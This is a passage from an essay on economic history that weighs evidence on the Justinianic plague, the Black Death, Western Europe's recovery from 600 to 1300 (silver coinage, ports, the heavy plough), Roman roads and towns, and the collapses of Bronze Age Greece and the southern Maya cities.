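Mordechai, Eisenberg and colleagues made the opposing case in *The Justinianic Plague* (2019). They reasoned that if a quarter or more of the population had died, other evidence should show it. They looked for a break in 541 in inscriptions, Egyptian papyri, coin finds, laws, shared graves and cereal pollen, and found none (Mordechai 2020, *Did the Justinianic Plague kill millions of people in antiquity?*). Shared graves were already becoming more common well before the plague, and the pollen suggested that farmers went on growing grain as before. Most texts that mention the plague do so briefly.

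Sarris objects to measuring the plague's importance by counting words. The historian Procopius interrupted a long account of Justinian's wars to describe the plague in Constantinople, and that interruption is better evidence than the number of words he used. Sarris also reads the laws differently, as a burst of emergency legislation in 542–545 followed by a sharp drop after 546. Coins are also a poor test of the plague's effects, because a government that has lost a quarter of its taxpayers still has to pay its soldiers.

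The pollen evidence is harder to dismiss, because pollen can reveal mass mortality. *Palaeoecological data indicates land-use changes across Europe linked to spatial heterogeneity* used 1,634 samples from 261 sites to study the Black Death, and confirmed devastating losses in some regions but not in others. A uniform loss of half the population in the 540s should therefore have left traces in pollen. But because plague deaths can vary so much between regions, unchanged pollen at a limited number of sites does not rule out severe losses elsewhere.

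Genetic evidence shows where the plague spread, but not how many people it killed. Researchers had already found plague bacteria in western graves, including some at Edix Hill, a rural cemetery in Cambridgeshire. In *Genetic Evidence of Yersinia pestis from the First Pandemic*, Adapa, Hendrix and colleagues (2025) reported the first from the eastern Mediterranean, at Jerash in modern Jordan. People there had put about 230 bodies in disused chambers of the racecourse between about 550 and 660. All five individuals whose DNA the team sequenced carried almost identical strains, which suggests a single, fast outbreak. *Temporal shifts in polygenic traits track major epidemics in Western Eurasia* (2026) links the plague to a late antique change in genes related to infection, but its figure of 25 to 100 million deaths comes from earlier estimates, not from the genetic data.

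The plague followed a sudden cold spell. Large volcanic eruptions in 536 and 540 put dust into the atmosphere, and the Roman official Cassiodorus complained that the sun's heat was feeble. Carbon in tree rings confirms that sunlight was weak in 536 and again in 541–544, according to *Volcanic dust veils from sixth century tree-ring isotopes linked to reduced irradiance*. The study hypothesizes that poor harvests and a lack of vitamin D made people more vulnerable to plague.

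*Climate change, society, and pandemic disease in Roman Italy* (Zonneveld, Harper and colleagues, 2024) reconstructs temperatures at intervals of about three years from the remains of tiny warm- and cold-water algae in a core of sea-floor mud from the Gulf of Taranto. The late sixth century was about 3°C colder than the warmest decades of the Roman period. Cold phases coincided with the epidemics of the 160s and 250s as well as the sixth-century plague. But three cases are few, and *Past pandemics and climate variability across the Mediterranean* finds no simple relationship between climate and pandemics, because other severe cold spells, such as the one after an eruption in 43 BC, had no known pandemic. The length of the sixth-century cold period is also in doubt. Researchers once dated it from 536 to 660, but *Settlement, environment, and climate change in SW Anatolia* reports a newer view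 that it was much shorter.

However many people they killed, neither plague nor volcanic cold can have started the western economy's decline, because Britain had lost its potteries and the Spanish interior its Mediterranean imports a century before the plague. They could have deepened it, though. Imports to coastal Spain dropped sharply around 550, and *Drought as a possible contributor to the Visigothic Kingdom crisis* identifies a drought there between 545 and 570, as well as a report of plague in 542. But people born in the sixth century were the tallest in Koepke and Baten's series before modern times, which is hard to reconcile with generations of famine.

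### The Black Death

The Black Death of 1346–1353 killed at least a third of Europe's people, and perhaps more than half, but the continent's techniques and markets survived. Survivors abandoned poor land and concentrated on the best fields, and employers had to compete for workers. In the formula, losing a third of the population with no change in A raises output per head by 18 per cent and lowers total output by 22 per cent. Losing half raises output per head by 32 per cent.

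Wages rose, and Kemp reports that men became taller. Women seem to have become shorter, which he also counts as a sign of better living conditions, because better-fed girls reach puberty earlier and stop growing sooner. He may be right, but if taller men and shorter women are both signs of better conditions, height is a less useful measure than he assumes in his argument about Rome.

The contrast with the period after Rome is clearest in manufactured goods. Fourteenth-century Europe lost a larger share of its people in a few years than the *Atlas* gives for the two and a half centuries before 450, yet potters still used wheels, mints still struck coins and merchants still had customers. Depopulation alone therefore does not explain what happened in post-Roman Britain. Population also recovered much faster after the plague. Devereaux thinks that many regions regained their earlier population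 in the fifteenth or early sixteenth century, whereas the western provinces in Frier's estimates took about a thousand years. After a plague, higher incomes help families raise more children, so the population tends to grow back. The Malthusian model has no similar mechanism for restoring A, which requires people to rebuild markets, coinage and specialised trades.

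## The recovery of Western Europe, 600 to 1300

Coinage began to revive in the seventh century, well before population did. In 600 the mints of the Frankish kingdoms, which covered most of modern France and part of Germany, struck small gold coins that were far too valuable for everyday purchases such as bread. By 700 mints on both sides of the English Channel were striking silver. Pirenne read the end of gold coinage as a symptom of decline, and kings who had run out of gold would have needed a substitute. But if miners were also digging new silver, the switch suggests that more people wanted money.

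### From gold to silver

Scholars had mostly assumed that the mints melted down old Roman silver or imported silver from the Mediterranean. Loveluck, McCormick and colleagues (2018), in *Alpine ice-core evidence for the transformation of the European monetary system*, tested this with a 72-metre core from Colle Gnifetti, a glacier on the Swiss-Italian border. They sampled the ice with a laser every 0.12 millimetres, so they could count yearly layers too thin for older methods. Their first count dated ash from the eruption of 536 to the year 500. They corrected the count by matching layers to that eruption, to an Icelandic one in the 930s and to the Black Death, when lead pollution collapsed. They estimate the remaining error in the seventh century at ten years or less.

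Lead in the core rises from the mid-620s and peaks around 640, 660 and 695. The first two peaks match changes in the coins. Around 640, moneyers in southern Gaul added so much silver that the gold content of their coins fell from over 90 per cent to between 31 and 61 per cent. These coins also contain a good deal of lead, which suggests the silver was newly extracted from lead ore. Around 660, pure silver coins replaced the mixed ones. A recent chronology of English graves also dates the first English silver coins to about 660, whereas coin specialists had dated the change to about 675.

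The silver probably came from Melle, the only place west of the glacier where archaeologists have dated smelting to the mid-seventh century. Lead levels in the ice core also follow Melle's later history. They peak near 805 and 825, when Charlemagne and his son Louis the Pious were striking coins there, and drop around 850, just after Vikings sacked the town.

The evidence for new mining is stronger than the evidence for its exact place or date. The ice samples were too small for isotope measurements, and the wind model used data from the summers of 1979 to 2014. The dates have a ten-year margin of error, so the lead peak dated to 660 could belong to 670, only five years before the old date for silver coinage. The lead also doesn't show whether moneyers struck more coins or just replaced gold, which had become scarce after the Byzantine emperors stopped subsidising the Frankish kings. Loveluck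 and colleagues suggest that specialists could find out by estimating how many dies the mints used. Either way, silver coins suited smaller purchases. Frankish and English pennies were so alike in weight and purity that merchants could use either from the North Sea to the Mediterranean.

### Ports, estates and Italian merchants

In the early 660s, people around the Channel still traded largely at seasonal beach markets such as Domburg in the Scheldt estuary. By the 680s there were large permanent ports at London and at Quentovic, south of Boulogne. Dorestad on the Rhine, Hamwic and Ipswich belonged to the same network. Most of these towns had no walls, and in the ninth century Viking raids helped ruin several of them or drove their inhabitants to safer sites.

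Inland, Frankish kings and monasteries organised much of their land into great estates. Tenants worked part of the week on the lord's own fields in return for small farms. In the 820s the abbey of Saint-Germain-des-Prés in Paris listed its tenants, their children and what each household owed, which is why historians know this system well. Similar surveys come mainly from rich abbeys between the Loire and the Rhine, so they are a poor guide to how most peasants lived. The great estates produced surpluses for sale, and some tenants paid part of their dues in coin. In 793–794 Charlemagne introduced a heavier silver penny, at 240 to the pound, a ratio that Britain kept until 1971.

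Civil wars and raids interrupted this growth in the ninth century, but after about 950 it became widespread. Europe's population roughly doubled between 1000 and 1300. *The Heavy Plough and the Agricultural Revolution in Medieval Europe* (Andersen, Jensen and Skovsgaard, 2013) cites Paul Bairoch's estimates that both the number of towns and the number of townspeople more than tripled between 800 and 1300.

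Italian merchants gained most from the revival of long-distance trade. Venice had always kept some contact with Constantinople, and in the late eleventh century the emperor exempted its merchants from tolls there in return for naval help. Merchants who lacked capital used the *commenda*, a contract under which an investor supplied the money and a travelling partner did the trading. The investor typically took three quarters of the profit and bore any loss of capital. This allowed people who never went to sea to invest in many voyages at once. By 1300 Italy was catching up with Egypt, then the richest part of the Mediterranean, according to Ian Morris (2010) in *Social Development*. Genoa and Florence began to strike gold coins in 1252, nearly six centuries after the Frankish mints had stopped making them.

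### Techniques lost, kept and gained

Western Europeans recovered without relearning everything the Romans had known. They did without some Roman techniques for centuries, used others more widely than before, and adopted several that Roman farmers had hardly used.

| Group | Technique | Dates and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Lost or rare | Hydraulic concrete, which sets under water | Roman engineers used it in harbours such as Caesarea, begun about 22 BC. Western builders had largely given it up by 600. |
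| Lost or rare | Long aqueducts | The Goths cut Rome's in 537. Popes repaired some, but Westerners built few new ones before the later Middle Ages. |
| Lost or rare | Large-scale brickmaking | It ended in Britain soon after 400. English builders were using new brick again by about 1200. |
| Kept and spread | Water-mills | Tree rings date a tide mill at Nendrum, in the north of Ireland, to 619. Domesday Book, the English survey of 1086, records about 6,000 mills. |
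| Kept and spread | Iron smelting | The Aldborough core contains rising iron pollution in the early sixth century and again in the seventh. |
| Kept and spread | Latin literacy | The clergy never stopped using Latin. Many Roman authors survive in copies from the ninth century. |
| New or newly adopted | Heavy plough | Ridged fields of the kind it makes date from about 1000 onwards. |
| New or newly adopted | Padded horse collar | European artists drew it from about 800. |
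| New or newly adopted | Three-field rotation | Written references begin in the later eighth century. |

Most of the lost techniques needed a very large customer. A concrete harbour or a fifty-kilometre aqueduct made sense for an emperor, but little sense for the ruler of a few small towns. A single estate or monastery could support a mill, a forge or a Latin school. Knowledge alone did not keep a technique in use. The Roman architect Vitruvius described how volcanic ash from near Naples makes mortar set under water. Monks were copying his book by about 800, but hardly anyone in the West was building that way then.

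Farmers could grow more without any new tool by switching to three-field rotation. Instead of sowing half their land each year and resting the rest, they sowed a third in autumn and a third in spring, and rested the remainder. On 120 acres, that raised the sown area from 60 acres to 80, an increase of a third. The harvest probably rose by less, because each field rested less often. Spring sowing also suited oats, which fed horses, and the padded collar let a horse pull from its shoulders. Horses worked faster than oxen but cost more to feed, and in the England of 1086 oxen still did most of the ploughing.

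### A test of the heavy plough

The older plough, or ard, scratches a groove in the soil. The heavy plough has a vertical blade, a lopsided share that cuts beneath the turf, and a curved board that turns the cut strip over. Turning the soil buries weeds and heaps the earth into ridges, which drain wet clay. In 1962 the historian Lynn White argued that farmers could not farm the rich clays of northern Europe properly until they had this plough, and that the extra food made larger populations and more towns possible.

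The heavy plough's origin is hard to date because its wooden boards rot, and a surviving vertical blade could have come from an ard, a lighter plough. A Lombard law of 643 contains an early form of the word "plough". Archaeologists have found lopsided ploughshares from the seventh to tenth centuries in south-eastern Europe, and three from Roman Britain. But the earliest dated plough ridges come from about 1000, so Andersen and colleagues date the plough's widespread use from then.

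They tested White's argument by comparing 268 European regions in each century from 500 to 1300. In simplified form, their equation is

y(i,t) = β × clay(i) × after(t) + region(i) + century(t) + controls + error

where y is either the density of towns or the density of population in region i and century t. Clay is the share of the region with fertile clay soil, and "after" is 1 from the year 1000 and 0 before. The region term removes permanent differences between places, and the century term removes growth common to all of them. The coefficient β therefore measures the extra growth on clay after 1000. Suppose clay districts went from two towns each to six while sandy districts went from two to five. The plough would get credit for one town out of the four that each clay district gained.

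Andersen and colleagues found that the heavy plough accounted for about 10 per cent of the growth in both towns and population density during the High Middle Ages. As a check, they repeated the test with soil suited to potatoes, which did not reach Europe until after 1492, and found no significant effect, as expected.

The population half of this result is weak. No country in continental Europe took a national census before Sweden did in 1749, and the regional figures come partly from the guesses in the *Atlas* cited earlier, divided among regions by fixed rules. The town data are better, but they record when a town was founded, not how large it grew. Timing is also a problem, because Denmark and Poland, which both have a good deal of clay, acquired stronger kings and a Christian church around 1000, and these could have encouraged towns whatever plough people used. A separate comparison of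 Danish counties largely avoids this problem, because they shared the same kings and church, and the clay districts gained more towns there too. The published version, *The heavy plow and the agricultural revolution in Medieval Europe* (2016), puts the Danish evidence first, and its abstract no longer gives the 10 per cent figure.

The method may also miss part of the plough's benefit. If grain from clay districts fed a town on sandy soil, that town's growth would lower the estimate of the plough's effect. Even so, most of the medieval expansion evidently had other causes. If Malthus was right, the plough increased Europe's population much more than it raised the ordinary peasant's income.

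### Knowledge kept in Constantinople and Baghdad

Western Europeans could also learn from neighbours who had kept knowledge and skills that the West had lost. Constantinople still had officials, lawyers and teachers who read ancient Greek, so people there had a reason to recopy old books, including Euclid's geometry, Ptolemy's astronomy and the works of Archimedes. Practical skills survived there too, though with interruptions. The Avars cut the city's main aqueduct during a siege in 626, and it was not restored until 140 years later, when the emperor Constantine V assembled thousands of workers to do it.

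From the later eighth century to the tenth, caliphs, officials and wealthy families in Baghdad paid to have most of the available Greek science and philosophy translated into Arabic. Hunayn ibn Ishaq, a Christian physician, and his colleagues translated dozens of works by the Greek doctor Galen, some of which no longer exist in Greek. Scholars writing in Arabic also went beyond these books. Al-Khwarizmi wrote the treatise that gave algebra its name, and Ibn al-Haytham reworked the theory of vision. Western readers therefore eventually received much that no Roman had known.

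Western Europeans received Greek and Arabic learning mainly through Spain, Sicily and Constantinople. After Christian armies took Toledo in 1085, scholars from across Europe went there to find Arabic books. One of them, Gerard of Cremona, translated about seventy works into Latin before he died in 1187, including Ptolemy's *Almagest*, the standard ancient work on astronomy. In 1269 William of Moerbeke translated much of Archimedes directly from Greek. Paper, a Chinese invention, also reached Western Europe through the Muslim world. People were making it in Baghdad by about 800, in Muslim Spain by the twelfth century and in Italy by the thirteenth.

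Some of this knowledge nearly disappeared. Archimedes's *Method*, which explains how he discovered his theorems, survives in a single tenth-century copy from Constantinople. In the thirteenth century a scribe scraped off the text and wrote prayers over it, and scholars recovered it only in the twentieth. Having several centres of learning gave some protection against such accidents, but people in Baghdad and Constantinople copied these books because they wanted to read them, not to preserve them for the West.

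### How long recovery took

The recovery time ranges from about six centuries to more than sixteen, depending on the measure.

| Measure | Roman peak | Peak regained | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population of western provinces (Frier) | AD 164 | 1100–1250 | 940–1,090 |
| Population of all Europe (*Atlas*) | AD 200 | about 1000 | 800 |
| Lead in Arctic ice, briefly | until the 160s | 770s | about 600 |
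| Lead in Arctic ice, for decades at a time | until the 160s | twelfth century | 930–1,040 |
| Energy use per person in the leading western region (Morris) | about AD 100 | 1600–1700 | 1,500–1,600 |
| Largest city in Western Europe | AD 175 | about 1800 | about 1,600 |
| Manuscripts made per century | unknown | unknown | unknown |

Nobody knows when book production in western Europe returned to its Roman level, because nobody can count the papyrus rolls that Romans owned. In *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (2009), Eltjo Buringh and Jan Luiten van Zanden estimated manuscript output from the sixth century onwards by scaling up the number of surviving manuscripts to allow for losses. Their estimates are about 14,000 manuscripts in the sixth century, 11,000 in the seventh and 44,000 in the eighth. Output reached about 200,000 in the ninth century, when Charlemagne and his heirs supported monastic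 schools. It fell by a third in the tenth century, then rose to about 1.8 million in the thirteenth. Book production thus passed its sixth-century level within two hundred years, but the sixth century was already a low point, so this doesn't show that production had recovered to its Roman level.

Western Europe's recovery looks slowest when measured by city size. Rome had about a million people in AD 175, according to *Growth*, a text by Morris reposted by michaelgheller, and no city in Western Europe matched that until London did around 1800. But in China, Chang'an probably reached a million in the seventh century and Kaifeng in the eleventh, so the world as a whole went without a city that large for at most about five centuries. Rome's size also depended on grain collected as tax, so a Europe without such a city was not necessarily poorer.

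The energy figures come from Morris's index of social development, which measures a society's ability to get things done. The index adds up scores for four traits: energy use per person, organisation (measured by the size of the largest city), war-making capacity and information technology. The society that ranked highest on a trait in 2000 gets 250 points for it, and others are scored in proportion. Morris weights the traits equally because he sees no good reason to prefer one. Americans set the top energy score in 2000, using about 230,000 kilocalories per person per day in food, fuel and materials. Morris puts the leading western region in 1800 at 38,000, which earns about 41 points.

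Energy use in the leading region fell from 31,000 kilocalories in AD 100 to 25,000 in 700, rose to 27,000 in 1300, and passed its old peak only between 1600 and 1700. Morris finds that a graph of energy use alone looks much like a graph of the full index.

A fall of a fifth seems mild for the end of the Roman West, partly because the index changes which region it counts as "the West". Morris scores only the most developed region descended from the first farming societies of south-west Asia. This was the central Mediterranean in AD 100, the eastern Mediterranean in 500, Egypt, Syria and Iraq in 700, and the Atlantic coast of Europe by 1500. The index therefore stops covering Italy and Gaul just as their economies contract, and covers Western Europe again only after it has recovered. For England in the early second millennium, Morris suggests about 21,000 kilocalories, a third below the Roman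 peak. The need for food also limits how far the figure can fall, because people cannot live for long on much less than 2,000 kilocalories a day.

Morris's late date for the recovery depends on his high estimate of Roman wealth. He puts the empire's core level with north-western Europe in 1700. Angus Maddison's income estimates put the empire closer to north-western Europe in 1500, which would shorten the recovery by about two centuries. Vaclav Smil's estimate of Roman energy use is far lower than Morris's, at between 4,600 and 7,700 kilocalories. Morris objects, reasonably, that this would place the Romans among the simplest farming societies on record. But he calls his own figures for 200 to 700 "impressionistic guesses" and uses lead pollution to support them, so his date does not independently confirm the dates from the ice.

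### Roads and town sites

As Western Europe recovered, Roman roads and town sites still influenced where people traded. Dalgaard, Kaarsen and colleagues (2021), in *Roman Roads to Prosperity*, divided the empire of AD 117 into cells of one degree of latitude by one of longitude. They measured how much of each cell lay within five kilometres of a major Roman road, and compared cells within the same modern country and language area. Cells with more Roman road now have more modern roads, more people and more light at night.

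Good land might explain both where the Romans built roads and which places later became wealthy. The army built most major roads to move troops, often in straight lines over difficult ground, but geography still explains about a third of the variation in where they ran. Dalgaard and colleagues therefore looked at North Africa and the Middle East, where people stopped using the roads after traders replaced wheeled vehicles with camels between the fourth and sixth centuries. Diocletian's price edict of 301 implies that carrying goods by ox-cart cost about 20 per cent more than by camel. In that region, places with more Roman road had more settlements in 500, but they do not have significantly more modern roads. If good land were the whole explanation, the link between Roman and modern roads should have survived there as it did in Europe.

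This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the centres of power in the Middle East also moved inland after the Arab conquests. The case also shows that the loss of a technique is not always a sign of decline, since a whole region stopped using the wheel for transport because it had found something cheaper.

In Europe, market towns probably helped to keep the old Roman routes in use. Dalgaard and colleagues examined a strip of Germany extending 100 kilometres either side of the Roman frontier. Medieval lords granted market rights to 398 towns there, mostly between the twelfth and sixteenth centuries, and these towns were more likely to arise on the formerly Roman side. The study cannot establish how much richer the roads made Europe as a whole, because a road may only draw business from elsewhere.

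Keeping the Roman pattern of towns could even be a disadvantage. *Resetting the Urban Network* (Michaels and Rauch, 2014) compared Britain, where town life virtually ended, with France, where many towns survived under Frankish rule. In 16 major towns of Roman Britain, the number of occupied rooms in private buildings fell by about 90 per cent between the early fourth century and the early fifth. Michaels and Rauch measured how far later towns followed Roman ones by dividing the chance of finding a later town near a Roman site by the chance of finding one elsewhere. From the early Middle Ages until about 1700, this ratio was about three times higher in France. Today 16 of France's 20 largest cities stand near Roman town sites, compared with 3 of Britain's.

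Roman towns had depended on roads, but medieval trade relied more on water. When the British built towns again, they could choose better sites, and their medieval towns were about two and a half times as likely as the Roman ones to have access to the sea, directly or by a navigable river. In France, the share of towns with such access hardly changed. In both countries, towns with access grew almost 10 per cent faster per century between 1200 and 1800, which over the whole period would make a town about 70 per cent larger than an otherwise similar one without it. Michaels and Rauch calculate that if every sizeable French town of 1200 had had access, their combined population in 1800 would have been 23 to 29 per cent higher.

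That figure is probably too high, because towns compete for people and trade, and some of the extra inhabitants would have come from other towns. A more conservative calculation, which moves only the towns that had a suitable site within 25 kilometres, gives a gain of 10 to 12 per cent. The British also got their better sites only after about 150 years without functioning towns, and the benefits came many centuries later to people who had suffered none of the losses.

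### Fragmentation and later growth

In *Escape from Rome* (2019), the historian Walter Scheidel argues that the Roman Empire contributed most to later prosperity by falling and never returning. At its height it ruled roughly four in five Europeans, and no later state came close. China, by contrast, reunited again and again. Scheidel thinks this difference, which began with the fall of Rome, helped cause the gap in wealth that opened over a thousand years later.

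Scheidel first explains why nobody rebuilt the Roman empire. The Germanic kings increasingly rewarded their soldiers with land, and so let the Roman tax system decay. Without taxes they could not pay large armies, and they had to share power with nobles, bishops and eventually self-governing towns. Most of Western Europe also lay far from the grasslands of Central Asia, whose horsemen repeatedly conquered their settled neighbours or drove them to unite in defence. Justinian, Charlemagne, the Habsburg emperor Charles V and Napoleon all failed to restore anything like Roman power over Europe. Scheidel doubts that small changes in events would have let any of them succeed.

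He then argues that division favoured growth. Rival governments needed money for war, so they had reason to protect merchants and borrow from them on acceptable terms. A ruler who banned a book or expelled a religious minority could not stop a neighbour from allowing the book or admitting the minority. When the king of Portugal refused to pay for Columbus's voyage, Columbus could ask the rulers of Spain, whereas an emperor over the whole continent could have ended the project by refusing.

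This argument has difficulty explaining timing. Western Europe was divided from the fifth century, but sustained growth in output per head began only in the eighteenth, and at first in only one country. Division was therefore at most a necessary condition, which is roughly what Scheidel claims, and something else must explain when and where growth began. Kenneth Pomeranz, in *The Great Divergence* (2000), gives more weight to Britain's accessible coal and to the land and slave labour of the Americas. Scheidel can reply that competition between states drove Europeans overseas, but that competition does not explain why northern England had coal.

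India was also politically divided for much of its history, but it had no industrial revolution of its own. Joel Mokyr's *A Culture of Growth* (2016) partly explains the difference by arguing that Europe combined political division with a shared intellectual life, in which scholars in rival states read the same Latin books and wrote to one another. This explanation also makes Rome's contribution harder to dismiss, since Latin and a common church were both legacies of the empire. Scheidel himself considers the possibility that later growth depended on Rome having existed as well as on its having fallen.

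His account of why Europe stayed divided is more convincing than his account of what division achieved. Several attempts at empire failed, so historians can compare them and look for common causes. But the first industrial revolution happened only once, and nobody can observe a Europe that remained under one government. Any benefit from competition between states also has to be weighed against the damage from their wars, such as the Thirty Years War of 1618–1648, which killed millions of people in central Europe.

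## Greece after 1200 BC and the Maya lowlands after AD 800

Western Europe eventually passed its Roman peak, and Greece also recovered beyond its earlier peak after a collapse around 1200 BC. By the fourth century BC, Greece probably had more than three times as many people as before the collapse. By contrast, the cities of the southern Maya lowlands, in what is now Guatemala and its neighbours, emptied after about AD 800, and in 1950 most of the region was still almost uninhabited forest.

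### Palaces and scribes

In the thirteenth century BC, rulers in a dozen or more palaces controlled much of mainland Greece and Crete. Archaeologists call their society Mycenaean, after the palace at Mycenae. The rulers ran some industries directly. In *Demographic and Domestic Economic Change in Early Greece*, the archaeologist Sarah Murray (2017) describes the wool industry at Knossos, on Crete, where the palace claimed the fleeces of about 100,000 sheep, or 30 to 50 tons of wool a year. Officials gave the wool to groups of women, at least 500 in all, who made it into cloth for rations. The cloth came back to the palace for finishing and was then probably exported.

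Palace scribes kept track of such work in Linear B, a script for an early form of Greek. It had nearly ninety signs for syllables, plus more than a hundred for goods such as sheep, wheels and oil. The spelling left out many consonants, so *pa-te* could mean "father" or "all", but a clerk who already knew what a list was about could tell which word was meant. The scribes wrote on damp clay and did not bake it, so most surviving tablets are those that hardened when a palace burned down.

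Fire destroyed most of the palaces around 1200 BC and in the decades that followed, and nobody rebuilt them on the old scale. The archaeologist Eric Cline blames a combination of drought, famine, earthquakes, invasion and revolt. According to GW Today's *The Real Ancient Apocalypse*, he now considers climate change the "preeminent driving force" behind the rest. Robert Drews instead argued that massed infantry with javelins had learned to beat the chariot archers that Bronze Age kings relied on. Murray's work is mainly relevant to another theory, that a breakdown in trade brought down the palaces by depriving their rulers of foreign luxuries.

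### How far Greece fell

Murray counted the settlements archaeologists have identified in each period. The number fell from 296 in the thirteenth century BC to 134 in the period after the palaces burned, and then to 90. She also compared finds of traded goods with her population estimates.

| Period | Population | Imported objects | Bronze objects | Greek objects found abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
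| 13th century BC | 600,000 | 209 | 6,600 | 9,600 |
| 12th to mid-11th century | 300,000 | 111 | 2,800 | 3,700 |
| Mid-11th to late 10th century | 300,000 | 77 | 1,500 | 100 |
| 9th and 8th centuries | 800,000 | 448 | 21,300 | 2,350 |

Earlier scholars thought the fall in population was much greater. In the early 1970s Anthony Snodgrass put it at over three quarters and Vincent Desborough at 90 per cent, both based on the number of known sites. Field surveys can show an even steeper drop in sites. One in the Southern Argolid found 27 from the palace period and only one definite site from the eleventh and tenth centuries. But archaeologists often fail to recognise the plain pottery of those centuries, and people may have moved around more and lived in flimsier houses.

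Murray therefore tried to estimate the population in two other ways. For the palace period she assumed fifteen palace towns of 60 hectares each, with 200 people per hectare. That gives 180,000 townspeople and, with two and a half country people for each, a total of roughly 600,000. For the low point she started from a conservative estimate of two million Greeks in the fourth century BC and worked backwards, assuming growth of 0.3 per cent a year. That gives about 330,000 people in 1000 BC, or 45 per cent fewer than in the palace period.

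Small changes to either assumption make a large difference. If the population grew by 0.25 per cent a year, the low point was 440,000, a fall of 27 per cent; at 0.45 per cent, it was 130,000, a fall of 78 per cent. The assumed average of 60 hectares for palace towns is a bigger worry, because Murray cites estimates of 32 hectares for Mycenae and 15 for Pylos. With an average of 30 hectares, the palace-period total drops to about 315,000 and the decline disappears. Murray, who calls her numbers "likely to be imprecise, but not insane", accepts that 60 hectares is probably too high but thinks there were more than fifteen palace centres, which would partly make up for it.

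The better evidence for a large fall is that so many settlements disappeared and most of the others shrank. John Papadopoulos denies that there was a dark age and argues that people dispersed into the countryside. Murray replies that the sceptics avoid giving figures and have no better explanation for why so little survives from 1200 to 900 BC. Murray's argument seems right, but while it supports a substantial decline, it doesn't show how large the decline was.

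Adjusted for the different lengths of the periods, Murray's counts come to about 56 imported objects per 100,000 people in the palace period, 59 just after it, 34 at the low point and 56 in the recovery. Murray concludes that Greece was never cut off from the Mediterranean, and that imports fell mainly because there were fewer people to buy them. If so, a breakdown in trade is unlikely to have destroyed the palaces. Johnston (2019), reviewing Murray's *The Collapse of the Mycenaean Economy*, finds the pattern enticing but warns that the sample is small and the population estimates unreliable. Seventy-seven objects are too few to show that trade per head held steady, but they show that ships were still coming.

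Exports fell far more than imports. On Murray's figures, the number of Greek objects found abroad dropped by about 98 per cent per head between the thirteenth century and the low point. Nearly all of these objects are pots, so Greeks may have traded things that leave little trace, such as cloth, animals or slaves, for their imports. But they had clearly stopped making goods on the scale of the palace workshops. Greek also lost the Linear B words for shipbuilder, wheelwright and perfume-boiler, though it kept those for potter and bronzesmith. The lost words suggest that fewer people made a living from a single specialised craft. They do not prove that the crafts themselves disappeared, since people on Greek islands evidently still had boats.

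Murray thinks the population had returned to its Bronze Age level by about 700 BC, which makes the recovery time roughly five centuries.

### How the neighbours fared

Greece was one of several societies around the eastern Mediterranean that suffered at about the same time. Cline compares them in *After 1177 B.C.* (2024) and ranks them in five groups in *The collapse that accidentally built the modern world*.

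| Group | Societies | What happened after 1200 BC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Phoenicians (coast of modern Lebanon), Cypriots | Phoenicians took over much of the sea trade, and Cypriots helped to pioneer ironworking |
| 2 | Assyrians and Babylonians (modern Iraq) | They kept their kings, writing and religion, but lost trading partners |
| 3 | Egyptians | The state survived, at times with three or four rival pharaohs |
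| 4 | Mycenaeans, and the Minoans of Crete | They lost their palaces and writing, and took about 400 years to rebuild |
| 5 | Hittites (modern Turkey), southern Canaanites | Their states vanished, and smaller kingdoms took their place |

Cline calls this ranking a gut feeling and is willing to move Egypt up or down a group. He would also move the Canaanites from the bottom group to the second if, as some of his colleagues believe, the Israelites, Moabites and Edomites of the following centuries were Canaanites under new names.

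Cline calls the Phoenicians and Cypriots "antifragile", the writer Nassim Taleb's term for things that gain from disorder, but this describes their success without explaining it. Science News' *‘After 1177 B.C.’ describes how societies fared when the Bronze Age ended* reports a more useful explanation, which is that attackers had sacked the ports that had dominated the sea routes, leaving the trade to the Phoenicians. In Big Think's *The real lesson from the first time globalization died*, Cline also suggests that great rivers helped Egypt, Assyria and Babylonia, that the Hittites were already weak from within, and that some societies were lucky. But rivers gave only partial protection. Griffiths (2024), in *After 1177 BC*, notes that Egypt faced 200 years of low Nile floods.

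For Greece, the main point is that several literate societies survived close by, and one of them was expanding its trade towards the west.

### The return of writing

Linear B disappeared because hardly anyone had used it. Specialists can identify only a few dozen scribes from the handwriting on the Pylos tablets. As Cline explains, the scribes used the script to list what entered and left the palace. The tablets record no dealings with Egypt or the Hittites, although excavated goods show that some took place. As far as anyone knows, Mycenaean Greeks wrote no letters, laws or poems in Linear B. Once the palaces had gone, there were no stores to list and nobody had a reason to train new scribes. Cline says the script had disappeared by about 1050 BC, but the latest known tablets date from when the palaces burned, so it may have gone out of use within a generation of the fires.

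A fall in population could also have caused the loss. *Progress, Stagnation, & Collapse* (abramdemski, 2021), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a given level of technology needs a minimum population, and that a society loses some of its technology when it falls below that number. One commenter replied that Bronze Age writing had depended on elites and so vanished with them. The Greek evidence supports the commenter, since even Murray's lowest estimate leaves well over 100,000 people, easily enough to support a few dozen scribes if anyone had wanted them.

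Greeks began to write again in the eighth century BC, or perhaps slightly earlier, by adapting the alphabet of the Phoenicians, whose ships called at Greek ports. The Phoenician alphabet had 22 letters, all for consonants. Greeks turned some of the letters they did not need into vowels, which let them spell almost any Greek word. Among the earliest surviving texts are lines of verse scratched on a jug from Athens and on a cup from a grave on the island of Ischia, off Naples. By the later seventh century, Greek cities were carving laws on stone. Potters, traders, poets and officials all used the new script for their own purposes, so writing no longer depended on one institution.

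A script's simplicity did not guarantee its survival. Scribes in the Syrian port of Ugarit had an alphabet of 30 letters, written in wedges on clay, and it disappeared when attackers destroyed the city in the early twelfth century. Cypriots kept a more cumbersome syllabic script, distantly related to Linear B. Someone on Cyprus used it to write a Greek name on a bronze roasting spit in about 1000 BC, and Greek-speakers there went on using such a script until the third century BC. Strictly speaking, then, Greeks never entirely stopped writing their language. Those on the mainland did lose the skill, and they later took up writing again by borrowing from the Phoenicians rather than the Cypriots.

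Without literate neighbours, the Greeks would have had to invent writing from scratch, which people have done very rarely. People in Mesoamerica did so, and the Maya inherited their invention.

### The southern Maya cities

Between about AD 250 and 900, the Maya lowlands contained dozens of rival kingdoms, with capitals such as Tikal, Calakmul, Palenque and Copán. Their kings set up carved stone monuments recording births, wars and ceremonies. Many have dates in the Long Count, a calendar that counts days from a fixed starting point, so scholars can often tell exactly when a king dedicated one, and can see when each dynasty stopped setting them up.

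In the southern Maya cities, the last known inscribed date is 799 at Palenque, 822 at Copán, 869 at Tikal and 909 at Toniná. These dates mark the end of royal commissions, but farmers could have stayed for generations afterwards. Most of the southern cities did eventually empty, as their people left or died without replacing themselves.

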